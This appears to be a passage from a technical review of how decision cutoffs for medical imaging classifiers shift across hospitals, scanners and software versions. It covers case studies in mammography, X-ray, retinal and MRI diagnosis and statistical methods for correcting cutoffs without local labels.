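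In Camelyon17, one of the *WILDS* benchmarks, a model must find tumour tissue in small patches of lymph-node slides. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth the outside validation images and a fifth the test images. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a network that was 96.6% accurate on new patches from the training hospitals but 78.7% and 67.3% accurate at the other two hospitals. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (2022) reports that standard training reached 84.9% at the validation hospital and 70.3% at the test hospital, and attributes the gap to the test images looking much more distinctive than the validation images.

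Good results at the validation hospital did not guarantee good results at the test hospital either. IRM and CORAL, two training methods meant to cope with shifts, both reached 86.2% accuracy at the validation hospital, better than standard training. At the test hospital they reached 64.2% and 59.5%, worse than standard training. These drops show that two hospitals outside the development data can be very different from each other. But accuracy falls both when ranking gets worse and when the cutoff is misplaced, so we can't tell from these figures how far a cutoff tuned at one hospital would miss at the other.

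*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) tests how well cutoffs chosen on one outside collection transfer to others. It uses four medical vision-language models, which process images together with text, to detect tuberculosis on chest X-rays. For each model, it chooses the highest cutoff at which the model finds at least 95% of the cases in the training part of TBX11K, a public collection. It then applies that cutoff unchanged to the validation part of TBX11K and to three other collections: Shenzhen, Montgomery and VinDr-CXR. A second round uses cutoffs chosen on Shenzhen instead.

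This is the right design for testing whether one outside collection can substitute for another, but its measure of success is coarse: a transfer succeeds if sensitivity in the new collection is at least 95%. Even without any shift, a cutoff that only just reaches 95% in one sample would fall below it in roughly half of new samples from the same source. A cutoff so low that nearly every image counts as tuberculosis would pass every time, which is why, according to the study, sensitivity must be read together with specificity.

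### Held-out development images

The usual alternative to an outside sample is a held-out part of the development data. It costs nothing extra and its labels follow the same policy as the rest of that data, but it contains no information about how the clinic differs from the development setting.

A cutoff chosen on the model's own data sometimes works well enough on outside images. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–based Automatic Detection Algorithm* describes a program that detects active tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With a high-sensitivity cutoff chosen on in-house images, the program found between 94% and 100% of cases in six outside collections. Its AUC was at least 0.977 in all six. When the scores for diseased and healthy patients hardly overlap, a cutoff that is somewhat off the ideal can still do little harm.

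In other cases, a cutoff that works on held-out images can miss many patients in a different collection. *ORDER-DR*, a system that grades diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs, had its cutoff chosen for 95% sensitivity on validation images from APTOS, a public collection. It found 94% of the patients needing referral in the APTOS test images but only 43% in another collection, Messidor-2. Raising the target to 99% increased sensitivity to 99% on APTOS but only 68% on Messidor-2. It also made the cutoff unstable, with a mean of 0.014 and a standard deviation of 0.015 across repeated runs.

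Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, measured how much setting the cutoff on held-out images helps and how much of the problem remains. They used a popular public collection of children's chest X-rays for recognising pneumonia. Its official validation set has only 16 images, so they set aside 770 images from the training pool, keeping each patient's images together. They trained nine networks and tested them on the official test set, which had 618 images after they removed duplicates. The table gives the average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity).

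| How the cutoff was set | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Default of 0.5 | About 0.70 |
| Youden's rule on the held-out images | 0.787 |
| Alert rate matched to the expected prevalence | 0.863 |
| Best possible cutoff, using the test labels | 0.870 |

Replacing the default cutoff with one chosen on held-out images improved all nine networks, by 0.090 on average. By comparison, the AUCs of the eight pretrained networks differed by at most 0.026. An "oracle" cutoff, chosen using the test labels, would have added another 0.083, so the held-out images gave only about half of the improvement possible from changing the cutoff.

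Almost all the remaining errors were false alarms. With the held-out cutoffs, the eight pretrained networks found at least 96% of pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 56% to 67% of healthy children. Vangala and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish training images from test images. It did so much better on images of healthy children (AUC 0.898) than on images of children with pneumonia (AUC 0.664). This fits the bound for specificity, since the healthy images differed most and specificity worsened most. The held-out images did not reveal the problem beforehand because the classifier could barely distinguish them from the rest of the training pool (AUC 0.542).

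Another experiment suggests how a held-out sample can share the faults of the training images. A simple program given only file properties, such as image dimensions and compression settings, predicted the diagnosis with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 within the training pool. On the official test set it scored 0.496, no better than guessing. The two kinds of training image evidently differed in how they were stored or processed. The experiment does not prove that the networks relied on this difference, but if they did, it would also have made the held-out images easier to classify than the test images.

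The prevalence rule in the table needs no test labels, only an estimate of the share of patients who are ill. It lowers the cutoff until the share of images classified as positive reaches that estimate. The rule recovered 92% of the difference between the held-out cutoff and the oracle. Because it doesn't fit individual labels, most of that difference must come from a real shift rather than from overfitting the oracle cutoff to these 618 images.

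However, the rule suits this test set unusually well, because 62.5% of the images show pneumonia. In the worked example with 5% prevalence, matching the alert rate to the prevalence would put the cutoff at about 1.95 and find only 52% of cases. Matching the two rates also makes the number of missed cases equal the number of false alarms, which is rarely the goal in screening. Vangala and colleagues present the rule as a way to check what causes the problem and do not recommend it for general use.

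### Public, enriched and altered images

A public collection from another hospital shows how the model behaves on unfamiliar images, but its main weakness is that someone selected the images for a purpose other than setting this cutoff. The Granada slides used by Hernandez and colleagues, which are not public, have the same problem. A pathologist picked each slide to contain a single type of lesion. The classifiers separated atypical ductal hyperplasia, an abnormal growth that is not cancer, from early cancer with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.96 on these slides, but only 0.67 to 0.70 on BRACS, where many slides contain several lesions. Hernandez and colleagues warn that hand-picked slides may be clearer than routine ones. A cutoff set on clear cases would miss subtler disease, just like one set on advanced disease.

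Enriching a sample with disease cases reduces the number of patients needed. At a prevalence of 0.8%, a random sample would need 12,500 patients to include 100 cases. Enrichment by itself changes only the prevalence, so it does not bias cutoffs set by a sensitivity target or Youden's rule, but it distorts cutoffs chosen to minimise total cost or maximise F1.

Enrichment often also changes the mix of disease. *Validation and real-world clinical application of an artificial intelligence algorithm* tested a program for breast biopsies on slides from France and Israel. The sample had equal numbers of invasive cancers, non-invasive or atypical lesions, and negative cases, with extra examples of some difficult types. This suits a test because it provides enough rare lesions to measure performance on each type. But a cutoff set for overall sensitivity on such a sample would be too low for a clinic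 where difficult lesions are less common.

In the worked example, suppose ordinary diseased images score 2 on average and difficult ones score 1. If half the diseased images in the tuning sample are difficult, 95% sensitivity requires a cutoff of −0.34. In a clinic where a fifth of diseased images are difficult, that cutoff gives 97% sensitivity and 37% specificity, whereas a cutoff of 0 would have given 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity. A developer who knows the clinic's mix can correct for this by weighting each type of image by its share in the clinic when calculating sensitivity.

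Developers without outside images can alter their own, for example by adding noise or changing the contrast. The labels stay correct and the supply is unlimited, but the usefulness of the altered images depends on how well developers predict the ways outside images will differ. The head CT study described earlier, *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification*, shows that the strength of the alteration can matter a great deal. In one of its two processing pathways, the median score of slices with a lesion was about 0.001 at one noise setting and 0.000014 at another, about 70 times lower. A cutoff between those values would flag more than half of the slices with a lesion at the first setting but fewer than half at the second.

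Choosing the wrong kind of alteration is just as serious. Hernandez and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell Granada patches from BRACS patches perfectly, even when the patches showed only fat. Standardising the colours did not reliably restore specificity, and lowered it from 22% to 15% in HISTAI. The sites therefore probably differed in more than colour, and a tuning sample made by recolouring BRACS slides would probably have missed the other differences.

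Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied how to keep predicted probabilities accurate when the images change, which is a related problem. They also say that random alterations help only if they capture the real shift. In eight tasks, four of them medical, they added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration images, about one for every ten ordinary images. Surprisingly, this made single models' probabilities more accurate on shifted data, though often less accurate on data like the training images. When they averaged the predictions of several models, the texture images tended to do harm.

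This finding is about probabilities and applies only partly to cutoffs. It could help a clinic that applies the cost rule, but not one with a sensitivity target, because a photograph of a texture is neither diseased nor healthy and so can't be used to measure sensitivity. The best-performing adjustments also often leave the model's decisions unchanged. One of them, temperature scaling, makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by the same factor. In a two-class model, this never moves a score across 50%, although it can move scores across a cutoff of 10%.

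### Several sites, pooled or at their worst

When a developer has images from several hospitals, the simplest approach is to pool them and set one cutoff. This cutoff meets the target for the pool as a whole but may miss it at individual hospitals. Xu and colleagues note a similar limit in conformal prediction, where some methods that combine data from several sources guarantee results only for new cases drawn from the same mixture of sources.

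A stricter approach sets a separate cutoff for each tuning hospital and keeps the lowest, so that every one of them reaches the target sensitivity. The table compares the two approaches in the worked example, where scores are 0.8 lower than in the development data at one tuning hospital and 0.8 higher at the other, and both hospitals have the same number of diseased patients.

| Where the cutoff is used | Sensitivity / specificity with the pooled cutoff (−0.09) | Sensitivity / specificity with the lowest cutoff (−0.445) |
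|---|---|---|
| Tuning hospital with lower scores | 90% / 76% | 95% / 64% |
| Tuning hospital with higher scores | 99.8% / 19% | 99.9% / 11% |
| New clinic with no shift | 98% / 46% | 99% / 33% |

The two shifts are equal and opposite, but they do not cancel out because nearly all the missed cases in the pool come from the hospital with lower scores. That hospital lowers the pooled cutoff from 0.355 to −0.09. At a clinic with no shift, the pooled cutoff would give a specificity of 46%, compared with 64% for the cutoff set on the development data.

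Sampling error aside, the lowest cutoff guarantees a sensitivity of at least 95% if the clinic's diseased patients have scores distributed like any mixture of those at the tuning hospitals. The clinic's sensitivity is then a weighted average of the hospitals' sensitivities, which are all 95% or higher at that cutoff. The guarantee does not cover a clinic outside the range of the tuning hospitals. If scores there were 1.2 lower than in the development data, sensitivity would be 89%.

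This guarantee comes with many false alarms. Similarly, Xu and colleagues object that worst-case methods in conformal prediction produce very wide ranges. Their method, which learns from several sources, produced ranges 37% smaller on average than a worst-case method, but they tested it on predicting quantities, not on classifying medical images. Small samples make the problem worse. If each hospital contributes only a few dozen diseased images, the lowest cutoff may reflect two or three odd images at one hospital instead of a real difference between hospitals.

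In each test, *Cyst-X*, the pancreatic cyst benchmark, left out one centre and set the cutoff on pooled validation images from the other six, aiming for a specificity of at least 90%. In the test with 12.5% sensitivity mentioned earlier, specificity at the left-out centre was 92.4%. The cutoff met its specificity target but missed most of the high-risk patients, so pooling six centres did not produce a useful cutoff for the seventh. The published percentages are consistent with finding 2 of 16 high-risk patients. With so few patients, the true sensitivity is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be above about 38%.

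### Why the tuning images cannot also be the test

Images used to set the cutoff can't also provide an independent test of sensitivity and specificity, partly because the cutoff is fitted to chance variation in those images. Suppose a developer picks the highest cutoff that detects at least 95% of 40 diseased images. It will detect 38 of them, so measured sensitivity is 95% by construction. By the formula above, sensitivity in new patients from the same hospital would average 1 − 3/41, or 92.7%. With 400 diseased images, it would average 94.8%.

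Choosing cutoffs on the evaluation images often inflates the measured performance only slightly. *CARE-X* (2026), a study of a model that interprets chest X-rays, first chose cutoffs on the same 1,047 images that it used to evaluate the model. It then repeated the analysis with cutoffs chosen on two thirds of the images and tested on the remaining third, rotating the thirds. Across four findings, the largest change in sensitivity or specificity was 0.038, when sensitivity for free air in the abdomen fell from 0.890 to 0.852.

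Reuse also hides the effect of the shift, which can matter far more. A cutoff tuned on an outside hospital's images is already adapted to that hospital, so its results there do not show how the model will perform at the next hospital, where the cutoff will already be fixed. *MIRTO* (2026), a protocol for evaluating programs that mark abnormalities on brain MRI, compares cutoffs chosen on validation images with cutoffs matched to the test images. It stresses that the gap between them is not purely optimism from tuning on the test set. It uses the test-matched cutoffs only to diagnose problems, not to estimate the results a hospital could expect in practice.

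The AUC does not depend on the cutoff, so an outside collection used only to set the cutoff can still be used to test independently how well the model ranks images.

Developers with a single outside collection can divide it. *TRUST* (2026) trained a breast screening model on one set of mammograms and applied it to another, called NLBS, using 20% of the NLBS images to set the cutoff and the other 80% to evaluate it. Dividing the collection removes the optimism that comes from setting and evaluating a cutoff on the same images, provided no patient appears in both parts. But both parts come from the same source, so the result applies to a hospital that sets the cutoff on its own labelled images. Developers need a third source, as in the tuberculosis study, to learn how the cutoff performs elsewhere.

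Developers can also keep the outside collection entirely for testing. *A small HER2 reader for routine H&E slides* (2026) describes a program that estimates from ordinary tissue slides whether a breast tumour has high levels of HER2, a protein used to guide treatment. Its developers wanted to use all their training slides without setting the cutoff on scores for slides the model had been trained on. They trained five models, each on a different part of the data, and scored every slide with a model that had not been trained on it. Youden's rule on those scores gave a cutoff of 0.27, which they applied unchanged to slides from Yale.

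Even so, outside data had some influence on the finished program. The developers trained the model from ten random starting points and kept the version with the lower-median AUC on outside images. Choosing a middling result avoids the optimism of choosing the best one, but the developers had still looked at outside results before settling on the model.

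## What happened when cutoffs were carried to new hospitals and scanners

Researchers have tested fixed cutoffs on new hospitals, scanners and software in breast screening, X-ray diagnosis, diabetic eye disease, and MRI of the brain and prostate. Most of these cutoffs produced a sensitivity or an alert rate far from the intended one. In some studies the classifier ranked the new patients about as well as the old ones, so a different cutoff could have corrected most of the problem. In others, the classifier also ranked the new patients less accurately.

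### Mia's first test in Grampian

Before NHS Grampian ran Mia alongside its live screening, researchers in Aberdeen tested the program on old mammograms and published the results in 2023. They used 55,916 examinations from one round of routine screening, April 2016 to March 2019, in which human readers had found 450 cancers. All five X-ray units were Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines. Mia's developers had trained it on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on images from the Selenia Dimensions.

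Mia ranked the women well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the vendor's preset cutoff of 0.1117, it recommended recall for 47.7% of them, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The researchers gave the vendor 16,204 examinations from the service, and the vendor used them to set a local cutoff of 0.2938.

Month-by-month figures for each unit also showed that Mia's recalls jumped on four of the five units during the study and stayed high. The image files showed that the jumps coincided with an upgrade of the X-ray unit's own software, while Mia had not changed. At the local cutoff, Mia flagged between 8.3% and 13.2% of women each month before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% after it. The units received the upgrade at different times, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation. The first human reader's sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, so the readers'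 own results gave no sign of the problem.

The vendor replaced the single local cutoff with two, 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for images from after it. The post-upgrade images included so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 more for this step. The table shows the results on the 45,444 examinations that were not used to set the cutoffs.

| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found, of 303 | Sensitivity / specificity |
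|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, vendor's cutoff | 21,929 (48.3%) | 298 | 98.3% / 52.1% |
| Mia, one cutoff per software version | 5,896 (13.0%) | 277 | 91.4% / 87.6% |
| First human reader | 2,446 (5.4%) | 261 | 86.1% / 95.2% |

Compared with the vendor's cutoff, the new cutoffs spared 16,012 healthy women a recall but missed 21 more cancers, or about 760 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. A service that preferred the vendor's cutoff would have to regard one missed cancer as worse than about 760 false alarms and recall almost half the women it screened. The comparison with the first human reader is closer, because Mia at its new cutoffs found 16 more cancers but raised about 215 extra false alarms for each.

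The count includes only the 303 cancers that human readers found, so the 21 misses would matter only if Mia replaced a reader. It leaves out cancers that the readers missed. At the new cutoffs, Mia flagged 47 of 138 cancers found between screening rounds, and the vendor's lower cutoff would have flagged at least as many. The table therefore omits some of the low cutoff's benefit, though only a very large number of such cancers would justify 16,000 recalls.

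In Grampian, the operating point shifted twice, first between the vendor's data and the local service and then between software versions, although ranking stayed strong. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, cites the case as a warning to buyers. A screening programme buys one software version calibrated for particular equipment, and both the software and the equipment will probably change during the contract.

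### Breast screening since then

In a retrospective test by Kelly and colleagues, Google's mammography system also recalled more of the women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions (10.9%) than of those imaged on an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia (6.3%). Mia's vendor had calibrated its program on the Lorad Selenia before the Grampian test. Both companies' programs flagged more women than expected on the newer model, so something in its images may affect such programs generally.

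The live trial that began in late 2023 is one of the few prospective studies in this group, although the system's output did not influence anyone's care. Using cutoffs set on mammograms about eight years old, the system flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one London service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the cutoffs after about two weeks, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both services. The new cutoffs met the team's aim of staying within two percentage points of the first reader only at the first service.

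The per-breast AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the operating point shifted without a visible loss in ranking performance. New scanners were probably not the only cause. Kelly and colleagues note that the human readers had also become more specific since 2016, which widened the gap between them and the system. The trial included only 73 cancers, too few to measure reliably how much the stricter cutoffs reduced sensitivity.

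The same system performed consistently across five screening services in the retrospective test, but each service had its own cutoff. The result therefore cannot show how a single cutoff would have performed at all five.

Blum and colleagues applied one cutoff, 23, to several machines. The Swiss mammograms they used to set it came from X-ray units made by three manufacturers. The researchers then applied Youden's rule to each type of unit separately.

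| Unit | Cancers | Flagged / sensitivity at 23 | Own cutoff | Flagged / sensitivity at own cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% / 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% / 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% / 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% / 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% / 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% / 77.1% |

The shared cutoff was too low for two types of unit and too high for the third. Separate cutoffs reduced the overall share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, while the number of cancers flagged rose from 109 to 111 of 130. At Grampian, by contrast, reducing recalls meant detecting fewer cancers. The gain from separate cutoffs is probably somewhat overstated, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested them on the same mammograms.

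An executive at the company that makes the software said its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic units. Cancers found at screening had a median score of 28 on the Philips units and about 75 on the others. Blum and colleagues consider the software's performance on Philips poor even with a separate cutoff, and suggest that a screening programme might have to stop using it on those units. The operating point clearly moved on Philips, but the evidence that the software also ranked images less accurately there is weaker. That evidence comes from 35 cancers, and the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips and 87.7% on Siemens, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

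Roschewitz and colleagues' simulated scanner changes, mentioned earlier, agree with these findings from real equipment.

### X-rays of hips and chests

*Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) tested a network that detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone, trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other X-rays from the same hospital, half of them showing a fracture, the network's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. On 81 X-rays from Stanford in California, the unchanged network's AUC was 0.980, and the difference from its Adelaide result was not statistically significant.

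At the preset cutoff of 0.62, the network's sensitivity dropped from 95.5% in Adelaide to 75.0% at Stanford, while specificity rose from 99.5% to 100%. It missed 10 of the 40 Stanford fractures. With so few fractures, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 59% to 87%, but even 87% is well below the Adelaide figure. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that the drop would make the system clinically unusable at Stanford, and they believed theirs was the first report of such behaviour in medical AI.

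They then searched the Stanford images for a cutoff that would bring sensitivity back above 95%, and found that 0.0001 gave a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 87.8%. Most of the problem was therefore that the original cutoff did not suit the Stanford images, though the lower specificity perhaps also reflects a slightly worse ranking of images with fractures above those without. Finding the new cutoff required labelled images from Stanford. It is also unreliable, because it depends on the scores of the two or three least obvious fractures in a sample of 40.

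More recent work on chest X-rays shows that cutoffs can be too high for one condition and too low for another at the same hospital. Chapagai and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and it detected no oedema in the Stanford images. Yet its sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, rose from 49.5% to 70.0% on images from the same hospital. Lowering every cutoff by the same amount would have helped with oedema but added false alarms for atelectasis.

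The operating point also shifted when ranking improved. On VinDr-CXR, the vision transformer's average AUC over ten findings was 0.886, up from 0.817 on images from its home hospital, probably because several readers had agreed on the VinDr-CXR labels. Its sensitivity for fibrosis (scarring of the lung) rose from 20.2% to 44.7%, an unplanned change, though one a doctor might welcome.

### Retinal photographs

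Studies of diabetic eye disease show that ranking and the cutoff can fail together. Both failed in the earlier example of *ORDER-DR*, whose cutoff for 95% sensitivity found only 43% of cases in Messidor-2. Specificity rose from 92.5% to 98.2%, a sign that the cutoff was too high for the new scores, but the AUC also fell from 0.976 to 0.861, which means the ranking was worse. On average, the system missed 262 of the 457 images that called for referral. Its developers describe the result at a similar cutoff as a "high-specificity operating profile", which is too favorable a description for a screening test that misses more than half the cases.

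Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a simpler network on the same collection, APTOS, and tested it on the same 1,744 Messidor-2 images. Sensitivity fell from 92.7% on APTOS to 35.0% on Messidor-2, specificity rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, and the AUC dropped from 0.984 to 0.795. The network chose the most probable of five disease grades, so these figures do not come from a tuned cutoff. The researchers also calculated the best cutoff for each collection under Youden's rule, which was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2.

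Boumeshed and colleagues then used the Messidor-2 labels to reset the cutoff, choosing it on four fifths of the images and testing it on the rest, in rotation. Sensitivity recovered to 67.6%, with a specificity of 77.7%. Youden's index had fallen from 0.87 to 0.32 on the new images, and the new cutoff raised it to 0.45. Even with labelled images from the new source, changing the cutoff recovered only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest came from the model's poorer ranking of the images.

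Results on APTOS, the home collection, did not predict how much worse a model would rank images from Messidor-2. *ORDER-DR* compared ten models whose AUCs were all between 0.972 and 0.981 on APTOS but ranged from 0.755 to 0.877 on Messidor-2. Boumeshed and colleagues trained their network four times from different random starting points. Its grading performance on APTOS was nearly the same each time, but its sensitivity on Messidor-2 varied from 16.0% to 35.0%. They report the best of the four as their main result.

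Some of the loss in performance may come from image processing rather than from differences between hospitals. When Boumeshed and colleagues skipped one contrast-enhancing step for the Messidor-2 images, sensitivity fell further, from 35.0% to 21.9%, and the AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.750. A hospital that installs a classifier with a slightly wrong processing step would see an effect much like that of a shift between populations.

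Labels may also play a part. Three retina specialists settled the Messidor-2 grades, if the study used the original file. The APTOS grades are less consistent. Of 221 pairs of duplicate images in the training data, 52 had different grades. Both studies also used the same two collections, so they are stronger evidence about that pair than about eye screening in general.

### Brain and prostate MRI

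The change was smaller in a study of meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. In *MRI-based preoperative WHO grade prediction in meningioma*, Huryol, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) combined two image models with a few clinical facts to predict which tumours were high-grade. They developed the combined model on 346 patients from four Turkish hospitals and tested it on 109 patients from a fifth. The AUC was 0.752 in development and 0.742 at the new hospital.

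They set three cutoffs on the development data and applied them unchanged:

| Rule on development data | Sensitivity at new hospital | Specificity at new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity | 83% | 49% |
| 80% sensitivity | 66% | 71% |
| Youden's index | 41% | 91% |

The classifier's ranking held up at the new hospital, but its cutoffs appear to have given fewer positives. The hospital had only 41 high-grade tumours, though, and the result fell short of the 90% target by about three patients, which chance could easily explain. It fell short of the 80% target by about six, which is harder to put down to chance. Huryol and colleagues also added these two cutoffs after the main analysis.

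Some of the shift may also have come from a change in how one of the image models computed its scores. In development, it scored each patient with a single network that had not been trained on that patient, but at the new hospital it averaged the scores of five networks. Averaging tends to pull scores towards the middle, and a cutoff set on the more spread-out scores would then miss more tumours even if the two hospitals were identical.

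The steady AUC is also somewhat less convincing because Huryol and colleagues tried 15 combinations of models and analysed in detail one that had the highest AUC at the new hospital. A model based on hand-designed measurements of texture and shape did much worse. Its AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.628, and its sensitivity at the new hospital was 27%.

For prostate cancer, Netzer, Eith and colleagues (2023), in *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system*, swapped cutoffs between hospitals. They trained a network on 806 examinations from Heidelberg and tested it on 250 others from Heidelberg, 250 from Düsseldorf and 140 from PROSTATEx, a public collection from another hospital. They tested the Düsseldorf patients twice, first using mostly readout-segmented diffusion scans and then mostly single-shot ones. Each row below gives the sensitivity and specificity, in per cent, of a cutoff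 chosen to reach at least 90% sensitivity on one set of examinations.

| Cutoff set on | Heidelberg | Düsseldorf, readout-segmented | Düsseldorf, single-shot | PROSTATEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heidelberg (0.18) | 91 / 71 | 83 / 60 | 74 / 66 | 76 / 76 |
| Düsseldorf, readout-segmented (0.12) | 93 / 59 | 90 / 50 | 86 / 58 | 87 / 50 |
| Düsseldorf, single-shot (0.08) | 95 / 46 | 94 / 39 | 90 / 48 | 97 / 37 |
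| PROSTATEx (0.11) | 94 / 56 | 90 / 46 | 86 / 56 | 91 / 49 |

Sensitivity fell by 8 to 17 points when the cutoff from the network's home hospital was used elsewhere. The cutoffs from the other two sources came closer to the target when each was applied to the other's patients, with sensitivities of 86% to 97%. In this case, a tuning sample from outside the home hospital would have served a new hospital better than the home data, at least for reaching a sensitivity target.

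The two Düsseldorf columns compare two scan types in the same patients. Heidelberg had trained the network on single-shot scans, yet the home cutoff worked worse on them, with a sensitivity of 74% against 83% on the type less like the training data. A cutoff does not necessarily work better on images that resemble the training data.

Netzer and colleagues found no significant difference in AUC, which was 0.87 in Heidelberg, 0.80 in Düsseldorf and 0.82 on PROSTATEx. They concluded that the network transfers well but that each institution needs its own cutoff. The network probably also ranked cases somewhat less well outside Heidelberg. With the cutoff reset to reach 90% sensitivity on each dataset, specificity was 71% in Heidelberg but significantly lower in Düsseldorf (50%) and on PROSTATEx (49%). All the scanners came from one manufacturer, so the study did not test a change of manufacturer,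 which caused trouble in mammography.

### Patient groups

A cutoff can keep its overall sensitivity at a new site and still produce more errors for some groups of patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* found the racial gaps in error rates described earlier using a single cutoff for every group and hospital. The study trained each classifier on pooled images, so its results show more about sharing a cutoff than about moving one to an unfamiliar hospital.

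Kelly and colleagues compared the system with the first human reader by ethnicity, age, deprivation and breast density in the five-service test and found no systematic disadvantage. However, they could not rule out that the system's sensitivity was more than five points lower than the reader's in two groups. One was women from the most deprived areas, although the system found more cancers than the reader in this group. The other was women of mixed ethnicity, who had only 21 cancers in total. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a convincing comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group. No study in this section had that many in its smaller groups, and the eight-week live trial had 73 in total.

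The system tended to flag too many Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly at operating points outside the range the study used. A service that moves its cutoff to cope with a new scanner could end up at one of those operating points, so a reassuring result for patient groups applies only to the cutoff at which researchers obtained it.

How a classifier compares with staff can also depend on who attends screening. Among women attending for the first time, Google's system recalled 7.1% and the first reader recalled 11.8%. Across all women, the system recalled more than the reader, at 6.5% versus 5.5%. The difference between the system's recall rate and the reader's would therefore vary between a service with many first-time attenders and one with few, even if both used the same equipment.

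Evidence on ethnicity is especially scarce. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that none of the studies it included had planned to report results by ethnic group.

### How far to trust these results

All of these studies except Google's live trial ran classifiers on stored images. They can show that scores shifted, but harm to patients can only be calculated, because no doctor acted on the alerts. Many of the sensitivities are imprecise because few of the patients had the disease. The Grampian study, with 303 cancers in its test data, measured sensitivity much more precisely than the hip or meningioma studies. Its finding about the software upgrade is even more reliable, because it is based on thousands of healthy women.

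Published failures probably exaggerate how badly a cutoff would perform in a well-managed installation. A fall in sensitivity from 94% to 43% makes a more interesting paper than no change, so uneventful transfers, such as the tuberculosis program that kept its sensitivity in six collections, may attract less attention. Many of the worst results also come from research models trained on one public collection and moved without local adjustment. By contrast, Warren and colleagues report that Google planned to set the cutoff on local cases before any NHS screening centre used its system clinically.

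Rafferty and Rajan defend tests with locked cutoffs by arguing that hospitals can rarely reset them. Both positions are reasonable, but for different buyers. A national screening programme can adjust a cutoff using thousands of past cases with known outcomes, whereas the Aberdeen researchers expected many individual centres to lack the data or expertise to do so themselves.

Failures also go unnoticed because of how studies test models and report results. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues cite a review in which only about a third of studies had tested their model in a new setting. Studies that do test in a new setting but report only the AUC cannot detect a displaced cutoff. Judged by its AUC alone, the hip-fracture network would have counted as a success at Stanford.

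## Correcting a cutoff without labelled images from the new site

A hospital that installs a classifier usually has plenty of its own images but few with confirmed diagnoses. It can still correct the cutoff if it makes an assumption about what has changed. Prevalence adjustment assumes that only the prevalence of the disease has changed, while score alignment assumes that the scanner or its software has changed but the patients have not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, point out that the task is impossible without some such assumption.

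### Adjusting probabilities for a new prevalence

Suppose the score is a calibrated probability of disease, p, and the clinic knows its own prevalence. The odds of disease are p / (1 − p), and the correction multiplies them by the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

If a model was tuned where half the patients were diseased, a patient it gives a probability of 0.50 has odds of 1. In a clinic with 5% prevalence, the prevalence odds are 1/19 instead of 1, so her odds become 1/19 and her probability 0.05. A patient with a probability of 0.90 goes from odds of 9 to 9/19, or a probability of 0.32.

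The adjustment doesn't change the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same. A clinic can either adjust every score and keep its cutoff, or keep the scores and apply the reverse calculation to the cutoff. For example, if a missed case is as bad as 20 false alarms, the cost rule sets a cutoff of 4.8% for adjusted probabilities, which corresponds to 0.49 on the original scale, based on the sample with 50% prevalence. A clinic that only wants 95% sensitivity doesn't need to adjust the scores, but if it does, it has to adjust the cutoff too.

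The formula follows from Bayes' rule if diseased images and healthy images each look the same as before. It also needs calibrated probabilities, because any error in the original probability carries through to the corrected one. If only 75% of patients with a score of 0.90 in the tuning sample had the disease, the true probability for the patient with that score in the new clinic is 14%, but the formula gives 32%.

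### Estimating the new prevalence

Some clinics can take their prevalence from medical records or epidemiological studies. Others can estimate it from the classifier's output on unlabelled images. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) notes that "classify and count", which uses the share of patients the classifier flags as the estimate, is biased under some kinds of shift. In the worked example, the cutoff of 0.355 flags 39% of patients when only 5% are diseased.

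Confusion-matrix inversion removes the bias by using the sensitivity and specificity already measured on labelled development images. The alert rate, a, consists of true and false positives:

a = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lipton and colleagues extended this idea, which epidemiologists had used since the 1960s, to modern classifiers with any number of classes. They imagine a chest X-ray model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the model flags about 0.1%. In January it flags 5%, and they suspect the true prevalence is even higher. If the model's sensitivity is 60%, for example, its false positive rate in August must have been about 0.04%, and the formula gives a January prevalence of 8.3%.

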